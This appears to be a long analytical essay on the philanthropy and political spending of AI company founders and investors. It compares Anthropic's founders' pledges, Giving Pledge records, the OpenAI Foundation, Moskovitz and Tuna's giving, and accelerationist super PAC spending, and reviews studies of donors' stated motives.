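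Singer argues for giving on the basis of what the money can do for people in need. Amodei's essay adds that a huge fortune is itself a danger. If the danger is the power that comes with the fortune, founders like him have to give up power as well as money. A founder who moves $16 billion into a foundation he runs no longer owns the money, but he still decides which researchers, campaigns and charities get it.

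The founders can keep their pledges without giving up control of Anthropic. They jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that this share has no economic value, so the founders could give away all their ordinary shares and still outvote all the other shareholders on these matters. The Trust limits their control by choosing most of the board. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic defended the arrangement by calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be, and control would let them refuse a dangerous but profitable plan. But the 80 per cent pledge addresses concerns about their wealth without resolving most concerns about their power.

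### Safety as a sales pitch

Critics suspect that Anthropic talks about safety because it attracts customers. Amodei agrees that safety helps the business. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so the company's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI. He means this as a defence, since a safe company that went bankrupt would have no influence. But it also makes his motives harder to judge, because an executive who cared only about profit would say the same things about safety if customers wanted to hear them.

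Some of the company's charity is also hard to separate from marketing. Claude Corps, which Daniela Amodei discussed with Fortune (2026) as an example of philanthropy built into the business, pays young people to work at non-profits. Anthropic gives at least 400 of these non-profits a $10,000 grant and free use of Claude. The grants add up to only about $4 million, and many of the recipients will probably go on to pay for Claude, though they may also find it very useful.

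### Rules that suit the company

Some people in Silicon Valley also think Amodei wants regulation in order to shut out competitors, according to Big Technology. Rules can have this effect whatever their purpose. If new reporting requirements cost every AI developer $20 million a year, they would take a fifth of a startup's $100 million budget but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue, which was $35 billion in the year to September 2026. Anthropic also supports strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, where several of its competitors are based.

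In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The company argued that effective rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours". By July it had raised its political-education giving to $40 million, and it again connected the money to chip controls and national security.

The reply is convincing for some of Anthropic's proposals. Its 2025 plan to make AI developers publish their safety practices would have applied only to the largest ones, so it would have spared the startups in the example. In June 2026 Anthropic also proposed letting the government "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models, so it would be among the first companies to have a release blocked. The chip controls are a better target for critics. They fit Amodei's stated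 views and the company's commercial interest equally well, so it is hard to infer his motives from his support for them.

### A small group of donors

Pirate Wires (2026), a tech publication hostile to effective altruism, makes the strongest complaint about the gifts themselves. It expected employees of AI companies to have well over $100 billion for philanthropy, about ten times what Andrew Carnegie gave, and to rely on a few grantmakers close to the movement, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Brian Mittendorf, who studies non-profit accounting at Ohio State University, told the publication that the money would probably go to different places than past fortunes did. Traditional donors favored museums and universities, while effective altruists also fund causes such as shrimp welfare (Woo, *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*).

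Pirate Wires objects partly because effective altruists don't put Americans first. Effective altruists would answer that this is deliberate, because they count everyone's wellbeing equally. The objection to concentrated influence is stronger, and it would still apply if the money went to art museums. Voters didn't choose these donors or their advisers, and an adviser who persuades a few dozen very rich employees could shape a whole field of research.

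Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July that there was plenty of room for other organisations and he did not expect his own to be overwhelmingly dominant. Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose charity funds research on wild animal welfare, said that effective altruists had learnt from FTX not to depend too heavily on one funder. He expects medium-sized donors to matter more. There should be many of them, since about 2,600 employees take part in the matching programme. But if TechCrunch's figure of $23 billion is right, they have pledged nearly $9 million each on average, and people with that much to give and little time to think about it often ask the same few experts for advice.

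Others doubt that the money will arrive. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who often criticises AI companies, said that Anthropic was "playing games". Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the Public Benefit Fund but didn't want to get too excited before seeing what it does. He also warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier tech donors who thought success in business had made them experts on charity.

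### Promises under pressure

Anthropic has already had trouble with one voluntary promise. In September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, it published a safety policy that would sometimes have required it to stop training more powerful models until its safeguards caught up. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recalls that people in the field compared this to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, and that employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Mowshowitz interprets the 2026 filing to mean that the company won't slow its most advanced work alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

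Anthropic's position is reasonable because a slowdown by one company might achieve little if its competitors carried on. But Anthropic could have seen this in 2023, when it had much less to lose by stopping.

Amodei has also loosened his position on whose money the company takes. Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. A year later, Amodei told staff that he planned to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would probably enrich dictators. In the message, which Tangermann quotes in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic*, Amodei called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult rule for a company to follow. He thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay among the leading AI companies without this capital.

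This follows from the argument for founding Anthropic. If the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders in AI, then whatever keeps the company there looks justified. The argument sets no obvious limit on what the founders may accept to stay there, so they need to set limits in advance and keep to them even when that means giving something up.

Anthropic seems to know that money might change its staff. It has been asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up on AI for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero, according to Fortune (2026). One candidate wrote anonymously that he had admitted he would not be happy. The question probably puts off some people who care only about money, but most applicants can guess which answer the company wants. The petition signed in July is better evidence of conviction, because more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic asked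 the White House to slow their own companies down when many of them were about to become rich from their shares.

### Telling conviction from justification

Anthropic's founders have fewer excuses for delay than most billionaires, so the speed of their giving will be revealing. A founder who gives away shares in an ordinary company may lose control of it. Anthropic's founders would lose the vote attached to each share they gave, but their special share would still give them a majority on most matters. They could already sign contracts setting dates for the transfers. Moskovitz and Tuna put their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025, which shows that shareholders didn't have to wait for the stock market launch.

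The founders have decent reasons to give more slowly. Good charities may not be able to use $113 billion quickly, and some founders might want to see what AI does to the world before they choose where to give. But they could still make their promises binding now, through a donor-advised fund or a foundation, and choose the recipients later. If the founders still hold nearly all their shares in five years and have signed nothing, the pledge will look much more like a way of defending the fortune.

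It also matters who gets the money. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco just after its launch. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for American children. Both gifts may do good, but someone who ranked causes by need would probably not have started with either, and both please governments that can help or hinder the company. They are tiny compared with what the founders have promised, so they would matter only if later gifts followed the same pattern.

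Gifts that work against Anthropic's interests would be the clearest sign that the founders give out of conviction. The founders could fund independent laboratories that publish faults in Claude, or groups that campaign for stricter laws than Anthropic supports. Grants for general AI safety research are weaker evidence, because that research may also improve Anthropic's products and supply it with trained staff.

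Choosing safety would cost Anthropic's founders the most money if the company had a profitable model that its own researchers considered too dangerous to release, while competitors were about to release something similar. A founder who had already given away most of his shares would lose less by holding the model back, so giving early would also make that choice easier.

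## What has been pledged and what has been paid

Anthropic's founders have had little time to keep their promise since the company went public, while the first signers of the Giving Pledge have had sixteen years. Outsiders can also partly check the records of the OpenAI Foundation and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and election filings show some of what accelerationist investors pay for.

### One gift, five numbers

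Suppose a founder worth $1 billion signs the Giving Pledge. She moves $100 million into a foundation, which approves a three-year, $15 million grant to a charity that runs clinics. The foundation pays $5 million in the first year, and the clinics spend $4 million of that on patients. A journalist could correctly report that she had promised $500 million, given $100 million, committed $15 million or paid $5 million.

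The foundation can also last for ever without shrinking if its investments earn 7 per cent a year and it pays out the legal minimum of 5 per cent.

Outsiders can follow the foundation's grants through its tax returns, but these usually appear a year or two late and don't show where money goes after it reaches a donor-advised fund.

### The Giving Pledge after fifteen years

The most thorough check on the Pledge comes from the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank in Washington. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, concentrated on the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, because the public has had longest to watch them. They collected these signers' gifts from foundation tax returns, press releases and news reports. They then estimated how much of a fortune each signer had given away:

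$$\text{share given} = \frac{\text{gifts so far}}{\text{current wealth} + \text{gifts so far}}$$

Of the 57 signatories, 43 were still alive, counting a couple if either partner was, and 32 of those were still billionaires. These 32 had become 283 per cent richer since 2010, or 166 per cent after inflation, and had given away an average of 17.8 per cent of their wealth. Only John and Laura Arnold had given away more than half. They had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given away 62 per cent of the combined total.

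The 57 signers had together given about $206 billion. About $164 billion of this, or 80 per cent, had gone to private foundations, and at least $5 billion to donor-advised funds. In 2023 the living signers' foundations held $120 billion and had a median payout rate of 9.2 per cent, well above the legal minimum. At least 24 of the 57 gave most of their money to institutions they had founded, mainly medical or educational ones.

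I think the 283 per cent is the least informative of these figures, although it got the most attention. It leaves out seven signers who dropped below $1 billion largely because they gave so much away. It also reflects a few enormous gains, such as Mark Zuckerberg's more than fortyfold increase. Only 15 of the 32 gained more than 200 per cent, so the typical gain was smaller than 283 per cent. American share prices roughly quintupled over the same period, so the group's wealth grew more slowly than the stock market.

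The formula also undercounts early gifts of shares. Suppose a founder's whole fortune is 100 shares worth $1 million each, and he gives away half of them. If the price then rises tenfold, he has $500 million left, and the formula credits him with giving $50 million out of $550 million, or 9 per cent. A similar effect lowers the figure for Warren Buffett, who set aside 83 per cent of his wealth for charity in 2006 and has been handing it over in yearly instalments. By the formula he has given about a quarter. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that a donor who had given nothing would be richer by "at least" the amount of the gifts.

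The Pledge also allows signers to wait until they die, so a living signer who has given only 10 per cent has not broken it. Collins and colleagues therefore call the 22 American signers who have died, whatever year they signed, the true test. Eight of them gave away at least half their wealth, including the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, who gave away his whole $8 billion fortune. The average for the 22 was 43 per cent, though some estates were still unsettled.

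The study values all 22 fortunes at $43.4 billion when their owners died, but values 14 of the same fortunes at $59 billion, which is impossible. It also counts eight signers who kept the promise and 13 who didn't, which adds up to 21, not 22. The conclusion that many signers die without giving half is probably still right, but the percentages may not be.

eJewishPhilanthropy's *SURVEY SAYS* points out that the institute generally criticises the policies that made such fortunes possible, and The NonProfit Times' *Nearly All Giving Pledge Dollars Go To Donors’ Private Foundations* warned readers that it had not checked the data independently. The institute did publish its data tables, so a sceptic can check them. Secret gifts would raise the signers' totals, but counting transfers to foundations as gifts makes the signers look better than they would if only money received by working charities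 counted.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether signing changes what people give. Fortune (2026) notes that George Soros never signed and has committed $32 billion to philanthropy.

### Signers who have turned critical

Some critics of billionaire giving have signed the Pledge themselves. Marc Benioff, founder of the software company Salesforce, objects to foundations and donor-advised funds and thinks the rich should give as they earn. In keeping with this, he and his wife have given about $1.1 billion directly to non-profits, far more than the $396 million their foundation holds.

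Elon Musk and Bill Ackman also signed the Giving Pledge. Ackman now considers philanthropy much less efficient than capitalism, and Musk thinks MacKenzie Scott's gifts do harm. Both object to giving as a method, and a signer who agrees with them has a reason to delay keeping the promise. A signer who leaves risks little except embarrassment, because the Pledge is voluntary and its administrators don't track what anyone has paid.

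Chuck Collins, who co-wrote the study, doesn't want the Pledge to close, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025). He and his colleagues want signers to give while they are alive and want stricter rules for foundations and donor-advised funds.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest charity in the United States by assets. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI's for-profit company and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the New York Times on the foundation's latest tax filing.

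The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held in December. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI only settled the foundation's stake that October. The foundation's earlier record is harder to excuse. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the non-profit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when it set up its for-profit arm. In 2024 it received $4,433 in donations and granted $7.6 million, when OpenAI was already worth far more than $100 billion.

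In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged to spend $25 billion, mainly on health and making society more resilient to AI, but set no deadline. In March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026).

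The OpenAI Foundation is keeping its one-year promise so far, but the promise is small for a charity of its size. A private foundation with $167 billion would have to pay out about $8 billion a year. That rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is not legally a private foundation.

Effective altruists would approve of some of the OpenAI Foundation's spending. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation hired Jacob Trefethen to run its work on curing diseases. He came from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that advises Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. But in 2025 the foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community non-profits, and an organisation that ranked causes by need would be unlikely to have started with those grants.

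OpenAI's foundation owned about 26 per cent of the company in October 2025 and also controls it. A 26 per cent stake doesn't normally give a shareholder control, so this control must come from separate governance rights. Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, described the plan as pairing the non-profit's existing control with a new equity stake. In principle, the foundation could therefore sell shares to pay for grants and keep control.

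The foundation's OpenAI shares are harder to sell in practice. OpenAI has put off its stock market listing, so the foundation would have to find private buyers, and a very large sale might lower the price of its remaining shares. The $26.8 billion in rights is a claim on shares the foundation doesn't yet own.

The arrangement also gives the foundation a conflict of interest. If its board thought a new model too dangerous to release, holding it back could cost the foundation billions that it would otherwise spend on curing diseases. Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation and the company, so he has to weigh safety against that money.

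The foundation has its stake because OpenAI grew out of a non-profit and regulators in California and Delaware had to approve its restructuring, so none of this is evidence that Sam Altman or anyone else at the company is generous. Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor who commented on Anthropic's donors, told WTOP News that tax forms are also a poor guide to whether OpenAI serves its charitable purpose, because an equally important question is whether its products serve humanity, which the forms do not report.

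### Moskovitz and Tuna

Moskovitz and Tuna signed the Pledge early and have the best-documented record of any donors close to effective altruism. They give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which Tuna chairs, researches causes and recommends nearly all the grants. Coefficient Giving is a limited liability company with affiliated non-profits, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*, so it could have kept far more of its work private than it does.

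Coefficient Giving says it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 in over 6,000 grants. That total includes money from other donors, who provided more than $200 million in 2025, and may include grants that Coefficient has approved but not fully paid. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* puts Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's own gifts through Good Ventures at more than $5 billion.

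Most of the money has gone to global health. Forbes India's *Change agents* lists the largest recipients there as the Malaria Consortium ($308 million), Evidence Action ($206 million for deworming, clean water and similar work) and Helen Keller Intl ($103 million, mostly for vitamin A). A grant qualifies only if each dollar does as much good as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year.

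Artificial intelligence is catching up quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these commitments:

- For AI safety and security, $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably more than $1 billion in 2026.
- For preventing biological disasters, $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. AI would then account for about half of the year's commitments, up from roughly a third in 2025, so the movement's funding is now shifting toward AI, as its attention already had. Global health funding has not fallen in dollar terms. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient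 raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion in July.

In both fields, donors trying to spend faster have made grants easier to approve. GiveWell lowered its bar this year from eight times its cost-effectiveness benchmark to six, and expects this to allow about $90 million of grants that it might otherwise have turned down. For a typical AI grant, Coefficient now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant's investigator. It approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. That speed may be sensible if time is short, but it leaves very large decisions to a few people.

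The share of their wealth that the couple have given depends on whether money in their foundation, Good Ventures, counts. In late 2025, according to Forbes India, they had donated more than $4 billion, had about $10 billion in the foundation and had a personal fortune of $11 billion. They had given 56 per cent of the $25 billion total, enough to keep the Pledge, if the foundation's money counts, and 16 per cent if only the donations do. Both figures leave out their donor-advised funds. Collins and colleagues didn't put the couple above half, perhaps because they wrote a few months earlier and because the foundation's $10 billion includes investment gains made after the couple transferred the money.

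The couple also gave up a large personal profit. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and in early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake into a non-profit. Tuna said this was partly to return any gains to philanthropy and partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Forbes put the stake at $500 million in November 2025. Matrice Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times article that says it would be worth billions a year later. An Anthropic listing was still far off when they made the transfer, so they knew they could be giving up a lot but not exactly how much.

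Their spokesman won't name the non-profit, so outsiders can't look up its tax return to see whether it has sold the shares, who runs it or where the money has gone. Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

### What accelerationist investors pay for

Accelerationists have mostly made investments, and much less of their record is public. Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, led a funding round of about $415 million for the French AI developer Mistral in 2023. The next year it joined a $1 billion round for Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI. Press reports usually give the size of the whole round, not the firm's share. A venture firm also invests mainly other people's money, such as pension savings, so we can't compare its investments with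 Moskovitz's gifts dollar for dollar.

Once an investment deal closes, the company has the cash, so there is no gap between promise and payment. The six partners of Andreessen Horowitz, including Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, also promised in 2012 to give at least half of their lifetime income from venture capital to charity. This was eleven years before Andreessen's manifesto called innovation philanthropic. Outsiders can't easily check whether the partners have kept their promise because their incomes are private.

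Political gifts are easier to trace. The main accelerationist group in the 2026 elections was Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation of AI. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The group said its network had raised $125 million in half a year, but the election filing for its main committee showed $50.3 million. The rest may have gone to affiliates, one of which doesn't have to name its donors.

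Public First, which wants stricter rules and has money from Anthropic and Dario Amodei, opposed Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. So the cautious camp outspent the accelerationists, at least through these two groups.

Public First and Leading the Future fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

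At least 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won, against 10 of 17 for Public First, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analysed the filings shortly before the vote and found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Sledge also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) concluded that most of the crypto and AI groups' spending on competitive races backed losing candidates.

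These groups received only part of what the donors spent on politics. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's total for the elections at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans' at $50 million. Musk, who backs neither AI group, spent more than $445 million. The $25 million that Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future in 2025 is about a fifth of their total, so they probably had aims besides AI policy.

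### The records compared

| Record | Promised | Transferred | Paid out or spent | Who controls it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 57 US signers of the Giving Pledge | At least half of each fortune, by death | About $206 billion, of which $164 billion went to private foundations | Up to $37 billion straight to charities, plus later grants from the foundations | Mostly boards that the signers or their families control |
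| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, with no deadline | $167 billion in shares and share rights | $41 million in 2025; several hundred million in 2026 | The foundation's board, which also controls OpenAI |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | At least half; they say they want to give the vast majority | About $10 billion in Good Ventures in late 2025, plus the Anthropic stake and donor-advised funds | More than $5 billion | The couple, advised by Coefficient Giving; an unnamed non-profit holds the Anthropic stake |
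| Andreessen Horowitz's AI investments | Nothing to charity | The firm's share of each round is rarely public | All of it, to the companies | The companies' managers and boards; the firm keeps shares |
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised, by its own count | $50.3 million in its main committee's filing | At least $54 million | The group's organisers |
| Public First | No public total | At least $20 million from Anthropic | More than $63 million | The group's organisers |

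### Motive and the money

The records can rule out some possible motives. They show that Moskovitz didn't take up AI safety to defend an AI fortune. He and Tuna gave $1 million to reduce the risks of AI about ten years ago and $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and he didn't invest in Anthropic until 2021. They also kept increasing their gifts after FTX made effective altruism embarrassing, although Tuna now prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label".

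The couple's choice of causes is also hard to explain by personal taste or business interests. When Tuna began, she interviewed hundreds of experts, and many told her to fund whatever she was passionate about. She says she cares personally about breast cancer research but leaves it to others because it already has plenty of donors. Her interest in that research is self-reported, but the $308 million for the Malaria Consortium is on record. The couple's giving is the best evidence in these records that an idea decided where a fortune went. It is much weaker evidence that the idea decided how much they gave, since they might have given just as much to hospitals and universities.

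Andreessen's payments are harder to interpret. He would have reason to pay to elect politicians who oppose regulation whether he sincerely believes it will lead to deaths or only wants his AI companies to be worth more, and the filings would look the same either way. Anthropic's gifts to Public First pose a similar problem.

Researchers could learn more by comparing Pledge signers with similar billionaires who never signed. Even if the signers gave more, the Pledge might not be the reason, because people who already meant to give are probably more likely to sign. The comparison would therefore have to follow each person's giving for several years before and after the signature. Foundation tax returns would allow this for some signers, though many set up their foundations at about the time they signed.

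## Surveys, text studies and experiments on motives and legitimacy

Most founders don't publish the records needed to compare their giving before and after they took up an idea. Researchers have instead studied what rich people write and tell pollsters, where companies send their donations, and how ordinary people respond to moral arguments. Hardly any of these studies were designed to sample effective altruist or accelerationist founders, so most conclusions about those founders are inferences from other groups.

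### Reasons in the pledge letters

People who sign the Giving Pledge usually publish a letter about why they give. For *How Billionaires Explain Their Philanthropy*, Schmitz, Mitchell and McCollim (2021) read 187 of these letters, from all but 22 of the individuals and couples who had signed by March 2020. They sorted the stated reasons into nine kinds. The most common was a wish to make a difference (79 letters), followed by gratitude (70), enjoyment of giving (54) and family upbringing (47). In 20 letters, signers warned that a large inheritance can harm children, and one signer mentioned guilt.

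The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group letters with similar combinations of reasons. It put 87 per cent of the letters in a group whose writers mainly described giving as a duty, learnt from parents or owed to the society that had helped them succeed. Writers of the other 13 per cent, about 24 letters, described it as the best use of money that would otherwise spoil their children or sit unspent. The division is tentative because two tests favoured two groups but one standard measure of fit favoured a single group.

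The smaller group resembles effective altruists in arguing from consequences, but the consequences its members mention are mostly for themselves and their families. The larger group doesn't sound much like Singer either. Its members give out of gratitude, which means repaying a debt, whereas Singer's duty to save a drowning child is the same for someone who inherited his money and owes nobody thanks. Education and health were the most common causes in the letters, and only two letters mentioned animal welfare. Sam Altman and Oliver Mulherin signed too late for the sample, but their thanks to the builders of society would put them in the larger group.

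Schmitz and his co-authors treat the letters as public statements and don't claim to know anyone's true motives. They think the grateful tone could be read as a defence of great wealth, and add that the writers don't openly acknowledge today's criticism of inequality. The last claim is slightly too strong, because Jorge Pérez, a Miami property developer whose letter they quote, blamed a "misdistribution of wealth" for the widening gap between rich and poor. His remedy was for "the lucky few" to contribute more, because government could not solve every problem.

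Brookings' *Technological innovators are changing philanthropy* describes an earlier analysis of pledge letters, which found that billionaires write mostly about the changes they want to make, often in business-like terms. This fits the high count for making a difference. The same analysis found that self-made billionaires were more likely to sign than heirs, so signers differ from other billionaires even before they pledge.

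### What founders believed before e/acc

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed technology founders and chief executives in February 2017, before e/acc existed, for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). They drew names at random from Crunchbase, a database of the industry, and 691 of the 4,245 people they approached replied. The typical respondent was a millionaire running a company of up to about 100 people. They also asked 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public the same questions.

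The founders were more left-wing on taxes than their reputation suggests. Some 83 per cent supported taxing incomes above $1 million more heavily, and 82 per cent supported universal health care even if it meant higher taxes. But 82 per cent also wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted unions to lose influence. The researchers asked everyone to choose between four combinations of these views:

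| Preferred policy | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly and tax the rich for social programmes | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Tax the rich, but don't regulate tightly | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Regulate tightly, but don't tax the rich for this | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

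The last column represents only about 70 people, so the comparison with the donors is more reliable.

Broockman and his co-authors tested whether founders oppose regulation simply because it costs them money. They asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and 93 per cent of founders said yes. They asked the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. None of the founders' profits depended on flowers, but 96 per cent of them said yes, while most of the public said no. Founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating banks, health insurers and oil companies, by about the same margin as for technology products. At Stanford, computer science students were less keen on regulation than biology students.

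These results support the selection reading. Most founders distrusted regulation five years before Verdon turned that distrust into a doctrine, and 44 per cent held a view that fits effective altruism, that trade policy should put the wellbeing of people abroad ahead of Americans'. Self-interest may still explain part of the pattern. Employers gain from weaker labour laws, and computer science students may hope to become employers soon. Supporting a tax in a survey also doesn't commit anyone to paying it. The results may not apply to billionaires, because a founder with $2 million and one with $20 billion face very different tax bills.

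For *A class for itself?* (2021), Brockmann, Drews and Torpey asked the 100 richest people in technology for interviews and got one. They then compared 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified English-language Twitter accounts with the same number from ordinary American users. Words connected with merit appeared in 4,633 of the billionaires' tweets and 2,267 of the others. The researchers concluded that the tech elite believes people earn their position.

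The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The software counted words without regard to context, and the list of merit words included "great", "value" and "plus". "Great" was one of the billionaires' two most common words, so a tweet calling a new product great would have counted as a tweet about merit. The researchers also say that the tech elite "denied" a connection between money and democracy, but they show only that words about the two rarely appeared together in the billionaires' tweets. They acknowledge that publicists may have written some of the tweets.

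Brockmann and her colleagues also compared the pledge letters of 17 tech billionaires with those of other signers, and found that the tech billionaires used religious words half as often. In the abstract, they say tech billionaires promise to make the world better no more often than other very rich people do, but in the discussion they credit tech billionaires with a more expansive and positive vision of philanthropy. Seventeen letters are probably too few to settle the matter.

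The evidence for a separate tech mentality is weaker among employees. In *The high-tech elite?*, Be'ery and Epstein (2025) used European Social Survey data from 2012–2020 and found that tech workers tended to be liberal and to value openness to change, but were neither uniform nor completely distinct from other people. Founders could still be more alike than their employees are.

### How AI executives change their language

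*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analyses 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025, two each by seven AI executives and investors, including Altman, Amodei and Andreessen. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology's power to solve complicated social problems, and Pérez-Urbina regards e/acc as a version of it that makes acceleration a moral duty.

Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences as supporting or opposing the doctrine. A promise of prosperity for everyone counts in favour, for instance, and a proposal to solve a problem without technology counts against. The weighted totals per 1,000 words, $P$ for and $A$ against, give two scores:

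$$\text{adherence} = P - A \qquad \text{balance} = \frac{\min(P, A)}{P + A}$$

A text with $P = 10$ and $A = 5$ has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. Balance ranges from 0 for a wholly one-sided text to 0.5 for a perfectly balanced one.

Both of Andreessen's texts were one-sided and strongly in favour of the doctrine. Amodei's remarks on safety policy at a 2023 government summit were the most strongly against it. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he expressed very high hopes for AI but insisted that technology would not be enough. Five of the seven authors moved towards the doctrine between their first text and their second. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged some risk, then justified it, played it down or proposed a technical solution. Only Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged no risks.

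Altman's score rose sharply in the two months between a newspaper article about who would control AI and a blog post about the prosperity it would bring. People rarely change their convictions that fast, and Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may come from the occasion and the audience. This explanation fits the record of Altman's statements to different audiences. It also makes the seven authors' trends hard to interpret, because each is based on two texts written for different purposes.

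The scoring is a problem for comparing the two movements because a technical solution to a risk counts in favour of the doctrine. An effective altruist who proposed better methods for testing dangerous models would gain points alongside the accelerationists. Pérez-Urbina also openly opposes the doctrine and defines the trust as excessive before any scoring begins. Pérez-Urbina says the next step is to check the executives' words against their companies' conduct.

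### Effective altruists and their own advice

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, regularly surveys effective altruists. Jamie E and David_Moss (2024) report in *EA Survey* that respondents in 2022 rated global poverty and AI risk highest, closely followed by the risk of biological disasters. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that at least half of the respondents to the 2024 survey thought every cause on the list deserved significant resources. So Moskovitz and Tuna, who fund both malaria nets and AI safety, divide their money much as ordinary members would.

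In 2024, 15 per cent of effective altruists surveyed said earning to give was their strategy, up from 2022, while 18.5 per cent chose research. In the 2020 survey, the median person who reported earning to give donated 4.58 per cent of income, or $2,000, and only about 30 per cent of those earning to give donated at least a tenth. The 80,000 Hours guide describes donating 20 to 50 per cent of income as typical.

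Some of the shortfall comes from people who had only recently joined. Rethink Priorities found in 2019 that the movement's most engaged members donated the largest share of their income, although they were less likely than moderately engaged members to be earning to give. This fits equally well with the ideas making people give more and with generous people becoming more involved. Respondents choose whether to take part, and the 2024 survey apparently had about 40 per cent fewer of them than the 2022 one.

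These surveys mostly describe people in their twenties and thirties with ordinary salaries, and founders might follow the advice more or less closely than they do. Evidence about larger donors comes from Giving What We Can, which estimates how much money its work adds. In one part of the estimate, it excludes any year in which a donor who had not taken its pledge gave more than $140,000, because the major non-pledge donors it surveyed said it had made no difference to their giving.

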